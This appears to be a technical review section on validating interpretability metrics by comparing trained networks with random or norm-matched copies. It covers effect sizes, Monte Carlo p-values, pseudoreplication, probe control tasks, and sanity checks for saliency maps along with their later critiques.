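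A more realistic metric could depend on the norm indirectly, because larger weights make attention more all-or-nothing. Merrill and colleagues multiplied all of a network's weights by 1,000 and checked whether its activations still pointed in the same direction. In the final layers of two trained language models, T5 and XLNet, the direction changed little, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. In most of the random networks, the similarity was close to 0. A metric that rewards sharp, selective activity might therefore favor trained networks because their weights are large, regardless of what those weights compute.

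Matching removes this shortcut. If researchers redraw the million weights with the trained standard deviation of 0.05, the new norm will also be about 50, typically within 0.04. It will be slightly higher than the trained network's norm in some copies and slightly lower in others, so the norm no longer separates the groups. A metric that still separates them must depend on something else. Heap and colleagues designed their redrawn networks to preserve weight norms for a similar reason. On several measures, these networks were closer to the trained network than the network at initialization was, and the researchers suspect that weight size is the cause.

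A trained network will still be more accurate than a random one with the same weight norm, and its weights will have patterns that independent noise lacks. A simple precaution is to record accuracy, weight norm and average activation size for every network. If any of these separates the groups as well as the metric does, the comparison is not evidence that the metric measures anything more.

Matching can also remove part of the difference that training makes. If large weights are part of how training makes attention selective, matched copies share some of what the trained network gained, and the gap will understate the effect of training. It is therefore useful to compare trained networks with both fresh and matched ones. A metric that separates trained networks from fresh ones but not from matched ones probably depends on weight size or something closely tied to it.

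### Systems that should receive the same score

A metric should also give equal scores to systems known not to differ. Otherwise, an unstable metric could separate two networks by accident.

The simplest comparison is between a network and a copy with its neurons in a different order. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) describes reordering the rows of one layer's weight matrix and its biases (the constants the layer adds), then reordering the columns of the next layer's matrix to match. Each neuron changes position but keeps the same inputs and outputs. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orders, and a sensible metric should score them all the same.

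Another change is possible in networks with ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) shows that multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, leaves the network's function unchanged. The weight norm fails this check because this rescaling can change it. For example, a neuron with one incoming weight of 3, one outgoing weight of 4 and no bias has a norm of 5. Doubling the incoming weight and halving the outgoing weight gives weights of 6 and 2, with a norm of about 6.3.

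Published measures have failed checks like this. Some researchers took a flat loss, meaning that a trained network's error rises little when its weights shift slightly, as a sign that the network would do well on new data. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) shows that rewriting the same function with different parameters can make a flat solution sharp or a sharp one flat. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) added a constant to every input without affecting the model, and several saliency methods then gave different explanations.

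Whether two systems count as equivalent depends on the claim being tested. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) describes a rule called implementation invariance, under which two networks that always give the same outputs must get the same attributions. That is reasonable for saliency maps, which concern the effect of inputs on outputs. It would be a bad rule for circuits, because two networks with the same outputs might compute them differently, one by adding numbers step by step and the other by looking up the answers in a table. Similarly, rotating the activations should usually change a metric for single neurons, but it shouldn't change the accuracy of an ordinary linear probe, since the probe can read any direction.

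Systems that should score the same will rarely get identical scores when the method involves chance, as SAE training does, so researchers need to know how much scores vary between systems in the same group. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which examines saliency maps for a weather forecasting model, compares the trained model's maps with those of five randomized models and, as a control, compares the randomized models with one another. A difference between the trained model and a randomized one is hard to interpret if two randomized models differ just as much.

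### A worked choice

The claim "these latents reflect computation learned in training", made about an SAE trained on a later layer of a language model, should be tested by comparing language models that differ in training. Noise inputs should not be the main null model, because they leave the trained layers in place. Rotating the activations belongs in the reverse check, because an SAE can use any directions and should find equally good latents after the rotation.

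If researchers also redraw the embeddings at random, a difference between the systems could come entirely from what the trained model learned about individual tokens, rather than from computation in its layers. Using the weights at initialization has the same problem, and those weights also differ in size from the trained ones. The best choice is therefore to keep the trained embeddings and redraw the layers' weights at random with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. Researchers should make several such copies and train a new SAE on each, using the same text and settings as for the original.

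They then need a metric for which the claim predicts a difference. An auto-interpretability score alone is a doubtful candidate, because a latent that is active only on the word "tasks" is easy to explain and needs no learned computation beyond the embedding. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely a latent's activity spreads over different tokens, using entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is token i's share of the latent's total activity in the examples where the latent is most active. A latent active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. High entropy isn't enough either, because noise inputs also produce latents that are active on many tokens but follow no pattern anyone can explain. A better metric would be the share of latents with both high entropy and a good auto-interpretability score, using cutoffs fixed in advance.

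This share should be higher in the trained model than in the redrawn copies. The gap should be almost zero at the embeddings, which are identical, and wider in later layers. Predicting this pattern partly makes up for having no theory of how large the gap should be. If the gap doesn't appear, the metric can't support the claim for that model, though the latents may still reflect learned computation that the metric misses. Heap and colleagues have already seen signs of this pattern in the Pythia models, so a fair test would use a different model family.

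## Measuring how well a metric separates the groups

After scoring both groups, researchers have to decide whether the gap between them is big enough to matter. The answer can depend on which statistic they use, because a gap can be large compared with the spread of the scores but tiny compared with the scores themselves.

### An invented example

Suppose someone trains five networks from different seeds, which fix random choices such as the starting weights, and makes five random networks with the same architecture. They then score all ten with a metric on which guessing gets 0.50. The scores in this example are invented.

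| Group | Scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.80, 0.82, 0.79, 0.83, 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Random | 0.78, 0.80, 0.77, 0.81, 0.79 | 0.79 |

The raw gap is 0.02. The standardized mean difference, or Cohen's d, divides the gap by the typical spread within a group:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s, where s = √[((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)]

M₁ and M₂ are the group means, s₁ and s₂ their standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of networks in each group. d is the number of standard deviations between the two means. Both groups here have a standard deviation of about 0.0158, so d is about 1.26. Small samples tend to exaggerate d, so Lakens (2013) recommends multiplying it by 1 − 3/(4(n₁ + n₂) − 9) in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*. For ten networks, this correction lowers d to 1.14.

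The separation AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen trained network outscores a randomly chosen random one. To calculate it, compare every trained network with every random one:

separation AUC = (wins + ½ × ties) / (n₁ × n₂)

Of the 25 pairs, the trained network scores higher in 19, ties in 3 and scores lower in 3. Counting each tie as half gives 20.5/25 = 0.82. A value of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means that every trained network scores higher than every random one. Peres (2025) calls this quantity Vargha and Delaney's A in *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests*. The measure uses only the order of the scores, so they don't have to be normally distributed.

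The trained networks score 0.31 above guessing and the random ones score 0.29 above it, so the difference is only 0.02, or about 6% of the trained networks' margin over guessing. The d and the AUC are both still large by the usual conventions, which set the cutoffs at 0.8 and 0.71.

### The Monte Carlo p-value

Researchers often have only one trained network, such as a published language model, but can make as many random copies as they like. They can then ask how often a random copy scores at least as high. With B random copies,

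p = (1 + number of random scores at or above the trained score) / (B + 1)

The added ones count the trained network itself. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of B + 1 networks. With 20 random copies, it would rank first by chance one time in 21, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100 copies, the minimum is 0.0099.

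Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain what goes wrong without the added ones. Suppose a researcher makes 20 random copies and uses the plain share that score at least as high as the trained network. Shares of 0/20 and 1/20 both meet the 0.05 threshold, and the trained network would get one of them by chance 2 times in 21, so the false alarm rate is 9.5% instead of 5%. The error matters more when there are many tests. They give the example of 30,000 genes, each tested with 1,000 random shuffles. About 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene had any effect, and no correction for multiple tests can raise a p-value of zero. Testing thousands of latents this way would cause the same problem.

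Making more random copies lowers the smallest possible p-value, but it can also make a test less likely to detect a real difference. *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* (2026) analyzes this problem. With 19 copies, a trained network reaches p = 0.05 by beating all of them. With 38, it still has to beat every copy, because losing to one gives p = 2/39, slightly over 0.05. With 39, it can lose to one and still reach 0.05. Sensible numbers of copies for a threshold of 0.05 are therefore 19, 39 or 99.

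In the invented example there are only five random networks, so the lowest p-value any trained network has is 1/6. Researchers can do better by testing the groups as a whole. There are 252 ways to split the ten scores into two groups of five, and 16 of them produce a gap of at least 0.02 in the predicted direction, so p is 16/252, or about 0.063.

### Why one number is not enough

A p-value depends heavily on the sample size. Peres gives the example of two groups whose blood sugar differs by 0.3 mmol/L, with the same spread in each group. The p-value is 0.278 with 10 people per group and 0.014 with 50.

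Cohen's d does not grow with the sample size, but it depends on the spread of the scores. If the invented scores varied ten times less from seed to seed, the same gap of 0.02 would give a d of 12.6. This can easily happen with random networks, which often get very similar scores. The separation AUC can't go above 1, so once every trained network scores higher than every random one, it is 1 whether the gap is 0.01 or 0.40. The raw gap shows how far the score exceeds the null model's, but not whether a change of seed could have produced the difference. Researchers should report the raw gap, d and the separation AUC together, along with each group's average and the score for guessing.

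Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, trained small language models on simple English stories or on computer code, then measured how well their activations predicted the brain activity of people reading sentences. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. On two collections of sentences, all five models trained on English beat all three random ones, so the separation AUC was 1 on both. The average score rose from 0.064 for random models to 0.122 for English models on the first collection, and from 0.274 to 0.325 on the second. These gaps are similar, at about 0.06 and 0.05, but random models reached about half of the English models' score on the first collection and 84% on the second. The models trained on code averaged 0.069 and 0.266, almost the same as the random ones, so their positive scores were not evidence that learning code makes a model's activations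 more like a brain's.

Some researchers now require both a reliable difference and a minimum size. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) counts a probe as successful only if it scores significantly above a null distribution and exceeds a 5% margin. The researchers chose this margin after seeing that probes applied before the critical part of a sentence scored between −2.62% and 1.65%. A margin based on known false positives is more informative than calling an effect "small" or "large", labels that Lakens and Peres both warn against taking too literally.

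### Counting networks, not latents

One SAE can provide thousands of latents, each with its own score, but scores from the same SAE are related. Treating them as independent observations is pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%.

The closest parallel to training a network and measuring its latents is treating a pregnant animal and measuring her pups. Ten pups from one treated mother aren't ten independent tests of the treatment, because they share everything else about that mother. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, surveyed experiments on parents and offspring and found that only 22% had repeated the treatment on enough of the right units to support their statistics.

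Suppose a researcher scores 10,000 latents from one trained network and 10,000 from one random network, and the scores within each network have a standard deviation of 0.2. If the averages differ by 0.01, a test that treats the latents as independent gives a p-value of about 0.0004. If network averages vary from seed to seed as much as in the invented example, two random networks will usually differ by more than 0.01, and the same test would find a statistically significant difference between them about 80% of the time. Scoring more latents would increase that percentage.

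Latents are the right unit of analysis when the claim is about the latents of one network. For instance, a researcher who scores correct and shuffled explanations of the same latents can treat each latent as one observation if the conclusion is limited to that network.

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) similarly distinguishes a claim about one trained model from a claim about the procedure that produced it. Researchers can test whether the original BERT differs from random networks using only BERT and many copies with random weights. To test whether training a BERT generally produces that difference, they need several trained BERTs. Sellam and colleagues released 25, which differ in their starting weights and the order of their training data. Each took about 4.5 days to train on 16 specialized chips, which helps explain why most studies use far fewer. They also released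 140 partly trained checkpoints, which can serve as intermediate groups in a known-groups test.

Sellam and colleagues estimate the uncertainty in the average score with a method called the Multi-Bootstrap. It randomly samples from the existing networks and from the test examples, allowing repeats in both, and recalculates the average score. Repeating this many times shows how much the result depends on which networks and examples the researchers used. With only one trained network, researchers can't estimate how much the choice of network matters.

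Researchers can get stronger evidence from a few networks by pairing them. Suppose that each random network in the invented example is the starting point of the trained network in the same position in the list. Training then raised the score by 0.02 in all five pairs, though real pairs would never agree so exactly. If training had no effect, the chance of all five changes going in the predicted direction would be 1/32, or about 0.031, compared with 0.063 without pairing. Pairing does not change the size of the difference, which is still only 0.02.

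### When there are few networks

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) compares three language models with one random copy of each, on a score where guessing gives 0.50. The trained models scored 0.801, 0.763 and 0.844, and their random copies scored 0.608, 0.603 and 0.679. The gaps are encouraging because they are large and all in the same direction. But with one random copy per model, the smallest possible Monte Carlo p-value for each model is 1/2, and the results don't show how much a second copy would have differed from the first.

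Three random networks are better, but the conclusion can still depend on the choice of test, as it did in Parra's results. If training makes no difference, the chance of five trained models all outranking three random ones, or the reverse, is 0.036. However, a test on the averages gave p = 0.145 after correction for the study's twelve comparisons, partly because three networks give only a rough estimate of how much random networks vary.

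A non-significant result like this doesn't show that the groups are equal. In the invented example, an ordinary t-test gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.003 to 0.043 for the gap. The interval includes zero, but it also includes a gap twice as large as the one observed. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* describes such a result as an absence of evidence for a difference, which is not evidence that there is none.

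To show that two groups are practically equal, researchers need an equivalence test. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains that they first choose the smallest difference that would matter, then use two one-sided tests to check whether they can rule out differences at least that large in either direction. In practice, they can check whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference between the groups lies entirely between minus and plus the chosen value. For the invented scores, the interval runs from 0.001 to 0.039, so the groups are practically equivalent if the smallest difference that matters is 0.05. If it is 0.03, five networks per group are too few to tell.

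A claim that a metric fails to separate trained from random networks needs this test, because a study with very few networks will often find no significant difference even when the metric works. It is also the right test for systems that should receive the same score, such as a network and a copy with its neurons reordered.

### Control tasks for probes

The best-known attempt to put a probe's accuracy in context is Hewitt and Liang's 2019 control task, which gives each word a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On the control task, a probe can do no better than tag every word it saw in training correctly and guess the rest.

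Hewitt and Liang used selectivity to choose better probes. Cutting a probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6, while its accuracy on real tags fell only from 97.3 to 97.2. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to keep probes simple, but it didn't reliably help. They also tested probes on the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. The original probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the control version of this task (93.0) than on the real one (92.3).

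They then ran what amounts to a small known-groups test. They kept ELMo's trained word vectors but passed them through untrained layers, and compared the result with the real ELMo. These are the results for the linear probe on parts of speech:

| Network | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
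| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Accuracy differs by only 0.3 points between ELMo's second layer and the untrained layers, while selectivity differs by 10.8. But 10.5 of those points come from the probe doing worse on the random tags when it uses the second layer. Hewitt and Liang interpret this to mean that individual words are harder to recognize from that layer, so a probe that still tags them correctly must be using something other than the word's identity. That is reasonable, but it means selectivity can rise when a layer loses information about words, even if parts of speech are no easier to read. The comparison also uses only one network of each kind, so it doesn't show how much selectivity varies between networks.

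Other researchers have objected to the control task itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task. The best strategy is then to memorize each word's tag and guess the most common tag for new words, which is unlike real tagging. *Probing via Prompting* found a case where selectivity gave the wrong ranking. Its new method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This gap made it the least selective method in the comparison, although another experiment in the same study suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes replacing accuracy with the number of bits needed to describe the labels given the activations. This measure also penalizes complicated probes, so researchers don't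 have to tune them for selectivity.

Researchers still use control tasks and can adapt them to whatever shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. To control for this, the researchers trained other probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better than their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

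Control tasks change the labels but leave the network as it is, so they can't show what training contributed. *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) has the same limitation, because it shuffles labels to test whether single neurons respond to medical concepts. A small p-value in this test shows that a neuron's activity is related to a concept, but that can also be true of a neuron in a random network.

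Comparing with a random network can also show that above-chance accuracy is misleading. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) tests whether a probe can locate a signal that researchers injected into a model's activations. When the probe was far from the signal, its accuracy was 14.8% with a strong signal and 14.1% with no signal. Both were above chance, but random networks were more accurate than the probe was with the strong signal, so its result was no evidence that it had detected anything.

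### BERT and Pythia against 100 random copies

The probing experiments on BERT and Pythia in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* all use the Monte Carlo test, with 100 random copies and a new linear probe for every model and layer.

On sentiment, no layer of the trained BERT was distinguishable from the random copies at a threshold of 0.05. For each layer, at least 5 of the 100 random copies did as well as BERT. This doesn't show that BERT and the random copies are equal, because the researchers didn't run an equivalence test. The design may also have favored the random copies, because the researchers averaged the activations over each sentence. Averaging removes most of the word-order information and leaves something close to a list of the sentence's words. A harder test would use sentences whose sentiment depends on how the words combine, as in "not bad at all".

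The trained BERT beat the random copies on parts of speech only in its middle layers, which is evidence that training made parts of speech easier to read there. The other layers also contain plenty of information about parts of speech, but much of it is already available from the tokens and remains after passing through random layers.

Testing many layers raises the chance of a false alarm. A Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers requires a p-value below about 0.0042, which takes at least 239 random copies, so 100 are not enough. Comparing BERT's best layer with the best layer of each random copy requires only one test and therefore fewer copies. Knauer and colleagues use a similar correction for their neurons.

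On place coordinates, the embeddings that Pythia-160m shares with its random copies gave an R² of about 0.45, roughly 100 standard deviations better than guessing. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The final trained layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random copies, but the gap in R² was only a little over 0.07. The standard deviation across the random copies must have been only about 0.003, so even a small gap spanned many standard deviations.

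*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concludes that the model learns to encode more spatial information than its embeddings contain. The comparison with random layers is weak support for this, because random layers lose information. A network that passed its embeddings through unchanged would keep an R² of 0.45 and also easily beat the copies with random layers. Showing that the later layers add geographic information requires comparing them with the embeddings, and in Pythia-160m the gain over the embeddings is small.

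In larger models, the gain over the embeddings is large. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B on the same collection of places. R² for latitude rose from 0.50 at the embeddings to 0.76 in a later layer of Pythia, and from 0.49 to 0.88 in Llama. But most of the improvement came from putting places in the right country. Simply guessing the average location of the places in each country gave an R² of 0.96. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and actual latitude was only 0.20 for Pythia and 0.35 for Llama. When Barenholtz held out a continent from the probes' training, the probes on both models did worse than guessing that continent's average location. The later layers make locations easier to predict, but these results are weak evidence that either model has anything like a map.

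## Saliency maps on trained and randomized networks

Saliency maps were the first explanations that researchers widely compared between trained and random networks. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed that highlighting a sensible part of the picture is poor evidence that a map can be trusted, although people tend to trust maps that do so. They ran an edge detector, which traces sharp changes in brightness, on the same photographs as the saliency methods. The edge detector uses no neural network, yet its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps.

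They then checked whether each method's map changes when the network changes. This is a known-groups test, but the methods produce pictures instead of scores, so researchers also need a measure of how similar two pictures are. Much of the later criticism is about that measure.

### The original tests

The parameter randomization test compares a trained network's map with the map for the same image after researchers replace some or all of the weights with random ones. Adebayo and colleagues first randomized the whole network at once. They also randomized it from the output to the input, adding one layer at a time, which they called cascading randomization. In a third version, they randomized a single layer and left the others alone, to see which layers a map depends on. They tested Inception v3, a large classifier of photographs, and small classifiers of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing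 (Fashion MNIST).

The label randomization test compares a network trained on the correct labels with one trained on shuffled labels. The second network was trained until it predicted the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training images, but it did no better than guessing on new images. If a method gives the same map for both networks, the map can't explain how the images relate to their correct labels.

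They measured similarity in several ways. Spearman's rank correlation, which they calculated with and without the signs of the values, compares how two maps rank the pixels. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of the two maps, and another measure compares the directions of their edges. All of these measures are close to 0 for unrelated maps and equal 1 for identical ones.

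| Method | How it makes a map | Effect of randomizing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures how sensitive the class score is to each pixel | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Weights the last convolutional layer's activations by their effect on the class score | Map changes |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies the gradient by the pixel values | Signs change, but the object's outline remains |
| Integrated Gradients | Averages gradients between a blank image and the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the images | Signs change, but the object's outline remains |
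| Guided backpropagation | Computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back | Almost no change |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a GradCAM map | Almost no change |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and GradCAM pass their tests, while guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM fail. In one example, they applied guided backpropagation to a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays. The resulting map was virtually indistinguishable from the map for a network with completely random weights.

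For the two methods that multiply by the input, the rank correlation with signs included fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but a bird in the photograph was still recognizable in the maps several steps later. Multiplying an image by random numbers leaves much of the image visible. This is especially clear with handwritten digits, where the background pixels are zero, so their product with any gradient is also zero.

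Shuffling the labels gave similar results. The gradient and GradCAM maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation maps changed too, but still highlighted most of the digit, so they could easily have passed for sensible explanations.

A network's architecture alone can produce edges in a saliency map. Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a network with one convolutional layer, which applies the same small filter all over the image. The gradient at a pixel depends on the filter and on the pattern of active units nearby. That pattern stays the same across a uniform area and changes at an edge, so the gradient does too, even if the filter is random.

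### Choosing a task where the correct map changes

Saliency maps from a trained network and a randomized one can be similar and both be correct. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains only a digit. A trained network should depend on the digit, and so will a random network that responds to whatever is in the image. Most ImageNet photographs show a single centered object, so their maps may be similar for the same reason.

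Yona and Greenfeld describe this as confounding, because the task determines both what the trained network learns and which images researchers test it on. They propose averaging the effect of training over several tasks:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × P(t | x)

Here S(x; M) is the saliency map for image x and network M. Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and P(t | x) is the probability of the task given the image. The original test included only ordinary tasks, such as naming the digit.

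They then built tasks in which the network has to ignore part of the image. In one, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to identify what was added and another to identify the digit, and both were right 99% of the time. In another, they placed two photographs together, for example an espresso and a baboon. The correct label always came from the same group of five categories, which included espresso but not baboon. They fine-tuned a classifier on these pairs until it was about 77% accurate.

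Guided backpropagation now passed. Its maps highlighted the espresso for the fine-tuned network, but both photographs for a random network and for the classifier before fine-tuning. The plain gradient maps did the same. The guided backpropagation method was the same as before, but the correct map now differed between the trained and random networks.

The evidence is a set of example maps that Yona and Greenfeld judged by eye. Judging by eye is less worrying here than in ordinary use, because they knew in advance which object determined the label. Comparing the digit network with the shape network is also a more demanding test than the original, because both networks are trained and accurate, so a method can't separate them just by detecting random weights.

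This criticism undermines the choice of task, and therefore the conclusion that guided backpropagation is independent of the network. Yona and Greenfeld still accept the requirement that a saliency method depend on the network it explains. The original failures also matter in practice, because someone looking at a guided backpropagation map of an ordinary photograph may not be able to tell whether the network has learned anything. But both methods pass on the new tasks, so the test gives no reason to prefer one of them. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that the requirement is too weak to distinguish between most saliency methods.

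The type of data also matters. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found that Integrated Gradients failed on photographs but passed on film reviews classified by BERT. Removing the multiplication by the input roughly halved the SSIM on photographs but made little difference on text. Each word has a long vector instead of a single brightness value, and adding up the values for one word lets positive and negative ones cancel out. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend making maps both with and without the multiplication.

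Scores on randomization tests can depend more on the network than on the saliency method. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) applied four methods to three networks that find objects in photographs, and scored how strongly the maps changed under randomization, using 15 sampled detections. All four methods scored 7 on the first detector and 5 on the second. On the third, the two versions of guided backpropagation scored 1 and the two versions of Integrated Gradients scored 5. Guided backpropagation did well on the first detector partly because that network has no ReLU neurons. The method discards negative values only at ReLU neurons, so without them it is the same as the plain gradient. A result therefore applies to a method on a particular kind of network and task, and may not carry over to others.

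### What survives when only the top layers are random

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, began with a conflict between two tests. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did poorly in cascading randomization but beat the gradient in an occlusion test. LRP passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs. In the occlusion test, researchers blur the parts of an image that a map rates as most important. If the map is good, the network's confidence should fall quickly.

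Part of the explanation is that cascading randomization leaves the lower layers intact until late in the process. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can use it, whether trained or random. A correct map should therefore leave the lake unmarked both before and after the upper layers are randomized. Binder and colleagues confirmed this with LRP on VGG-16, another image classifier. After they randomized everything above layer 12, LRP still marked the outline of a fish as relevant and the lake as irrelevant.

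Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose a neuron receives two groups of positive activations, and every activation in the strong group is at least K times as large as any in the weak group. Binder and colleagues work out how likely the weak group is to outweigh a positive contribution from the strong group when the weights are random, with a normal distribution and a mean of zero. The probability is at most

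½ − arctan(K / √(n_weak / n_strong)) / π

where n_weak and n_strong are the sizes of the groups. If the groups are equally large and K is 10, this is about 3%. If there are 100 times as many weak activations as strong ones, it rises to 25%. The random layers change the output, but much of it still comes from the same parts of the image.

Skip connections preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones. The LRP map barely changed, which was correct because the network had barely changed. Zhang, Bengio and Singer's results on resetting single blocks of ResNet152 are consistent with this.

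This is a good argument against ranking methods by how quickly their maps change during cascading randomization, because a method can score better by adding changes that the network doesn't justify. It is not an argument against the requirement that an explanation should change when the network's parameters and behavior change, which Binder and colleagues accept. It also doesn't explain the X-ray result, where every layer was random.

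They also object more broadly that a partly randomized network is unlike anything people would use, so it is unclear what practical question the test answers. That is a fair criticism of the intermediate steps, but when every layer is random, the test clearly addresses whether the map depends on anything the network learned.

### Similarity measures that reward noise

The second part of Binder and colleagues' explanation is that common similarity measures favor noisy maps. For two patches A and B, SSIM contains the expression

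[(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

Here μ is a patch's mean, σ² its variance and σ_AB the covariance between the patches. C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the patches have the same mean and variance, the expression nearly equals their correlation.

Suppose the saliency maps a method produces before and after randomization have a correlation of 0.40. If we add independent noise with three times the original variance to each map, the covariance stays the same but both variances quadruple, so the correlation falls to 0.10. The noisy method seems much more sensitive to the network, although the added noise contains no information about it.

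Adebayo and colleagues had already collected evidence of this problem. To check what high similarity scores mean, they compared gradient maps for 50 photographs with random noise and found an average SSIM of 0.00027. This shows that a high SSIM doesn't arise by chance, but it also means that a method producing pure noise would score almost perfectly on the randomization test. Gradients in deep networks often resemble noise, which may partly explain the gradient's good result.

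SSIM can also overstate similarity. In Padmanabhan and colleagues' experiments, a checkerboard pattern in one randomized detector's maps raised their similarity to the trained detector's maps, even when the pattern had shifted across the image.

Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to decide whether randomization has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. But low similarity alone is not enough to show an effect, because pure noise would also pass.

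*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two repairs. The Smooth version averages each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image before comparing networks, which removes much of the noise. Similarity scores rose strongly for gradient-based methods but hardly changed for guided backpropagation. The gap between the best and worst methods shrank only a little, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16. Smoothing may also make a method look better than it is in practice, because users normally see the noisy map.

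The Efficient version doesn't compare the two maps directly. It measures how much more complex the map becomes when the whole network is random:

score = (complexity of random network's map − complexity of trained network's map) / complexity of trained network's map

Complexity is the entropy of the map's values, which is high when the values are spread evenly over many levels. If complexity rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the score is 0.25. A map of random noise should score about 0, because its complexity is the same for both networks.

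This version ranked guided backpropagation above the plain gradient, the reverse of the original order. It also gave random maps lower scores than the original test did, as it should. But in some settings LRP, GradCAM or SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, ranked lower than random maps. This can happen when a map becomes simpler after randomization, because its score is then negative even though the map has changed. Entropy also ignores where the values are in a map. If a map highlighted the espresso before randomization and the baboon afterward, with the same mix of values, its score would be 0. Yona and Greenfeld's tasks produce this kind of change, so the Efficient version can miss it.

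### Testing the metrics themselves

Since different metrics rank the same methods differently, researchers also need a way to compare metrics. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) introduces a framework for this called MetaQuantus. It changes the image or the network's weights and checks how a metric responds. Small changes, which leave the predicted class the same, should barely affect the metric's scores or its ranking of methods. Large changes, which alter the predicted class, should make the scores clearly different and worse. The framework combines a known-groups test with a check that similar systems get similar scores.

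MetaQuantus averages four results into a number from 0 to 1. On ImageNet, ten metrics scored between 0.480 and 0.698, and the parameter randomization test was close to the top at 0.697. The Pointing Game, which checks whether a map's highest point is on the object, was one of the weak metrics. Its score got worse in only 2.6% of cases when the researchers made large changes to the network's weights.

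These numbers are hard to interpret because one of the four results is the average p-value from comparing a metric's scores before and after small changes. If the differences are only random, p-values average about 0.5, so even a perfectly good metric will usually lose half the credit for that result, and a score of 0.697 is better than it seems.

When Hedström and colleagues scored their repaired tests with MetaQuantus, at least one repaired version scored higher than the original in each of the 16 combinations of task and methods. The margin was sometimes as small as 0.001, and no version scored above 0.74. They state that MetaQuantus measures reliability. It can't establish validity, because that would require knowing the correct explanation.

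### Recent uses

Researchers still use the test and its variants. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, includes the test and notes that it can apply to any kind of explanation for which researchers can define similarity. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) randomizes layers from the top, from the bottom and one at a time. In both cascading orders, its maps lost their structure as soon as the first layer was randomized. This is encouraging, but noise would also give low correlations. *REPEAT* (2024) applies the Efficient version to uncertainty maps, and *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) uses the test for remote sensing images.

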